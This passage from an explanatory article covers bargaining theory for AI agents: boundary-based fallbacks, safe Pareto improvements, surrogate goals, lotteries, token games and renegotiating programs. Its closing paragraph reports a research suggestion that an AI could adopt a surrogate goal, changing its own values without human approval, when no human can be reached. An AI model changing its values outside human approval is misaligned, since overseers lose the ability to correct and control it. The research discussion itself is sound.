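If A would hurt B by breaking into B's workshop, A would be crossing a boundary, so the fallbacks exclude the break-in. They are 30 each, and the split is 50/50. An equilibrium fallback, by contrast, would include the break-in if A would profit from it. If A would hurt B by no longer buying from B, A would cross no boundary and could still use B's loss as leverage.

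Under this proposal, the dispute becomes one about where the boundaries lie. The trumpeter and the pianist live next door, and sound passes through the wall. If each musician's boundary includes the right to play at home, the fallback is that both play. Maximizing the Nash product with the earlier made-up ratings then gives the trumpeter three evenings out of four. If each musician's boundary includes the right to quiet, the fallback is that neither plays, and the pianist gets three evenings out of four.

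Critch presents the idea as research to pursue and gives no formula for locating a boundary. Critch also notes that states at war are often fighting over the boundaries themselves. A reader of the post suggested treating each violation as an escalation, with a new round of bargaining inside tighter boundaries each time. The designer would then need a fallback for each round.

### Making failure less costly without changing who gets what

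Safe Pareto improvements leave the threat in place and try to reduce the damage if talks fail. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) defines them as changes in how parties bargain that make every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. The parties reduce the damage conflict would do but commit to bargaining as if the damage were the same.

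One method is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that a party gives its AI agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the party really cares about. In the test case, B could make its agent care about A not burning A's own money. The agent would treat a threat to burn 4.9 units as seriously as a threat to spend 5 on hurting B by 40, so A would prefer to threaten to burn money, which costs slightly less.

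| A's threat | Split if they agree (A / B) | Payoffs if talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hurt B by 40 at a cost of 5 | 67.5 / 32.5 | 25, −10 |
| Burn 4.9 of A's own money | about 67.5 / 32.5 | 25.1, 30 |

If talks fail, B is 40 units better off and A is slightly better off. If they succeed, A keeps the full advantage from its threat. A program that recalculated the Nash product from the new failure payoffs would give A only about 47.6, so A would have no reason to switch threats. The baseline in the objective must therefore stay at (25, −10), even though that outcome can no longer happen.

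DiGiovanni treats the preserved bargaining power as an advantage. A change that led a party to demand more might make conflict more likely, and one that led a party to demand less could let others exploit that party. The parties also don't have to agree on what is fair. But a party with an unfair advantage keeps it, so a safe Pareto improvement can't resolve Rawls's objection to division by threat advantage.

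Parties can also replace a fight with a lottery. In an example from Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory hold a lottery for it instead, and each has the same chance of winning the lottery as it had of winning the war. If the territory is worth 100, A would win the war 60% of the time and the war would cost each side 20, then on average fighting is worth 40 to A and 20 to B, while the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B.

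The same idea works when the parties can't agree on what would happen without a deal. In the version of Chicken above, each player may expect to dare while the other swerves, so neither accepts an even split. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have them play a "token game". Each player secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. The papers have no effect by themselves, but the players have committed in advance to act in the real game, and pay each other, according to what the two of them wrote.

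| | Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes in the real game, which pays 8 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, and player 1 transfers 3 to player 2. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, so each gets −2 on average.

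Every payoff v from the original game (without conceding) has become 0.5v + 2.5, so the players' strategic incentives are unchanged and they should play as before. No outcome is worse for either player, and the payoff from a clash rises from −9 to −2.

Only some games allow such an improvement, and how many do depends on what the players can commit to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that letting players commit to destroying some of their own payoff makes new improvements possible. Letting them pay each other makes improvements substantially more common and larger in randomly generated games. If they can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token game's result, an improvement exists in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary.

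Individual parties may still refuse to take part. A party might worry that others will demand more once failure is less harmful, much as insured people may take more risks. The parties might also prefer different improvements, which creates a new bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies parties that act through computer programs able to respond to each other's code. It constructs improvements through "renegotiation", in which each program makes its original demand and, if the demands clash, the programs switch to an outcome better for everyone.

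DiGiovanni gives an example in which A demands half the influence over a new AI's values, and B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both keep their demands. If neither gives way, they still fight for control, but without the device.

Macé and colleagues explain that each party would choose such a program for itself when the parties commit independently, can verify each other's programs, and don't expect the others to bargain more aggressively in response. Under these conditions, every party gets at least what it would get in the efficient deal it likes least. If A and B both develop threats and carry them out, each ends up with −15. If the possible deals give a party anything from nothing to all 100 units, the bound guarantees each party at least 0 instead.

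DiGiovanni wants to relax these conditions, because real parties often commit one after another. Timing can also matter in less obvious ways. A party might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other side would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the other side should object in such a case.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents built on language models can respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. It compares four methods that use prompting, further training, or scaffolding (extra software around the model). Scaffolding worked best, and further training also worked better than simple prompting.

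Developers could also block surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a conflict left no humans able to approve, the rule would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach anyone to ask.
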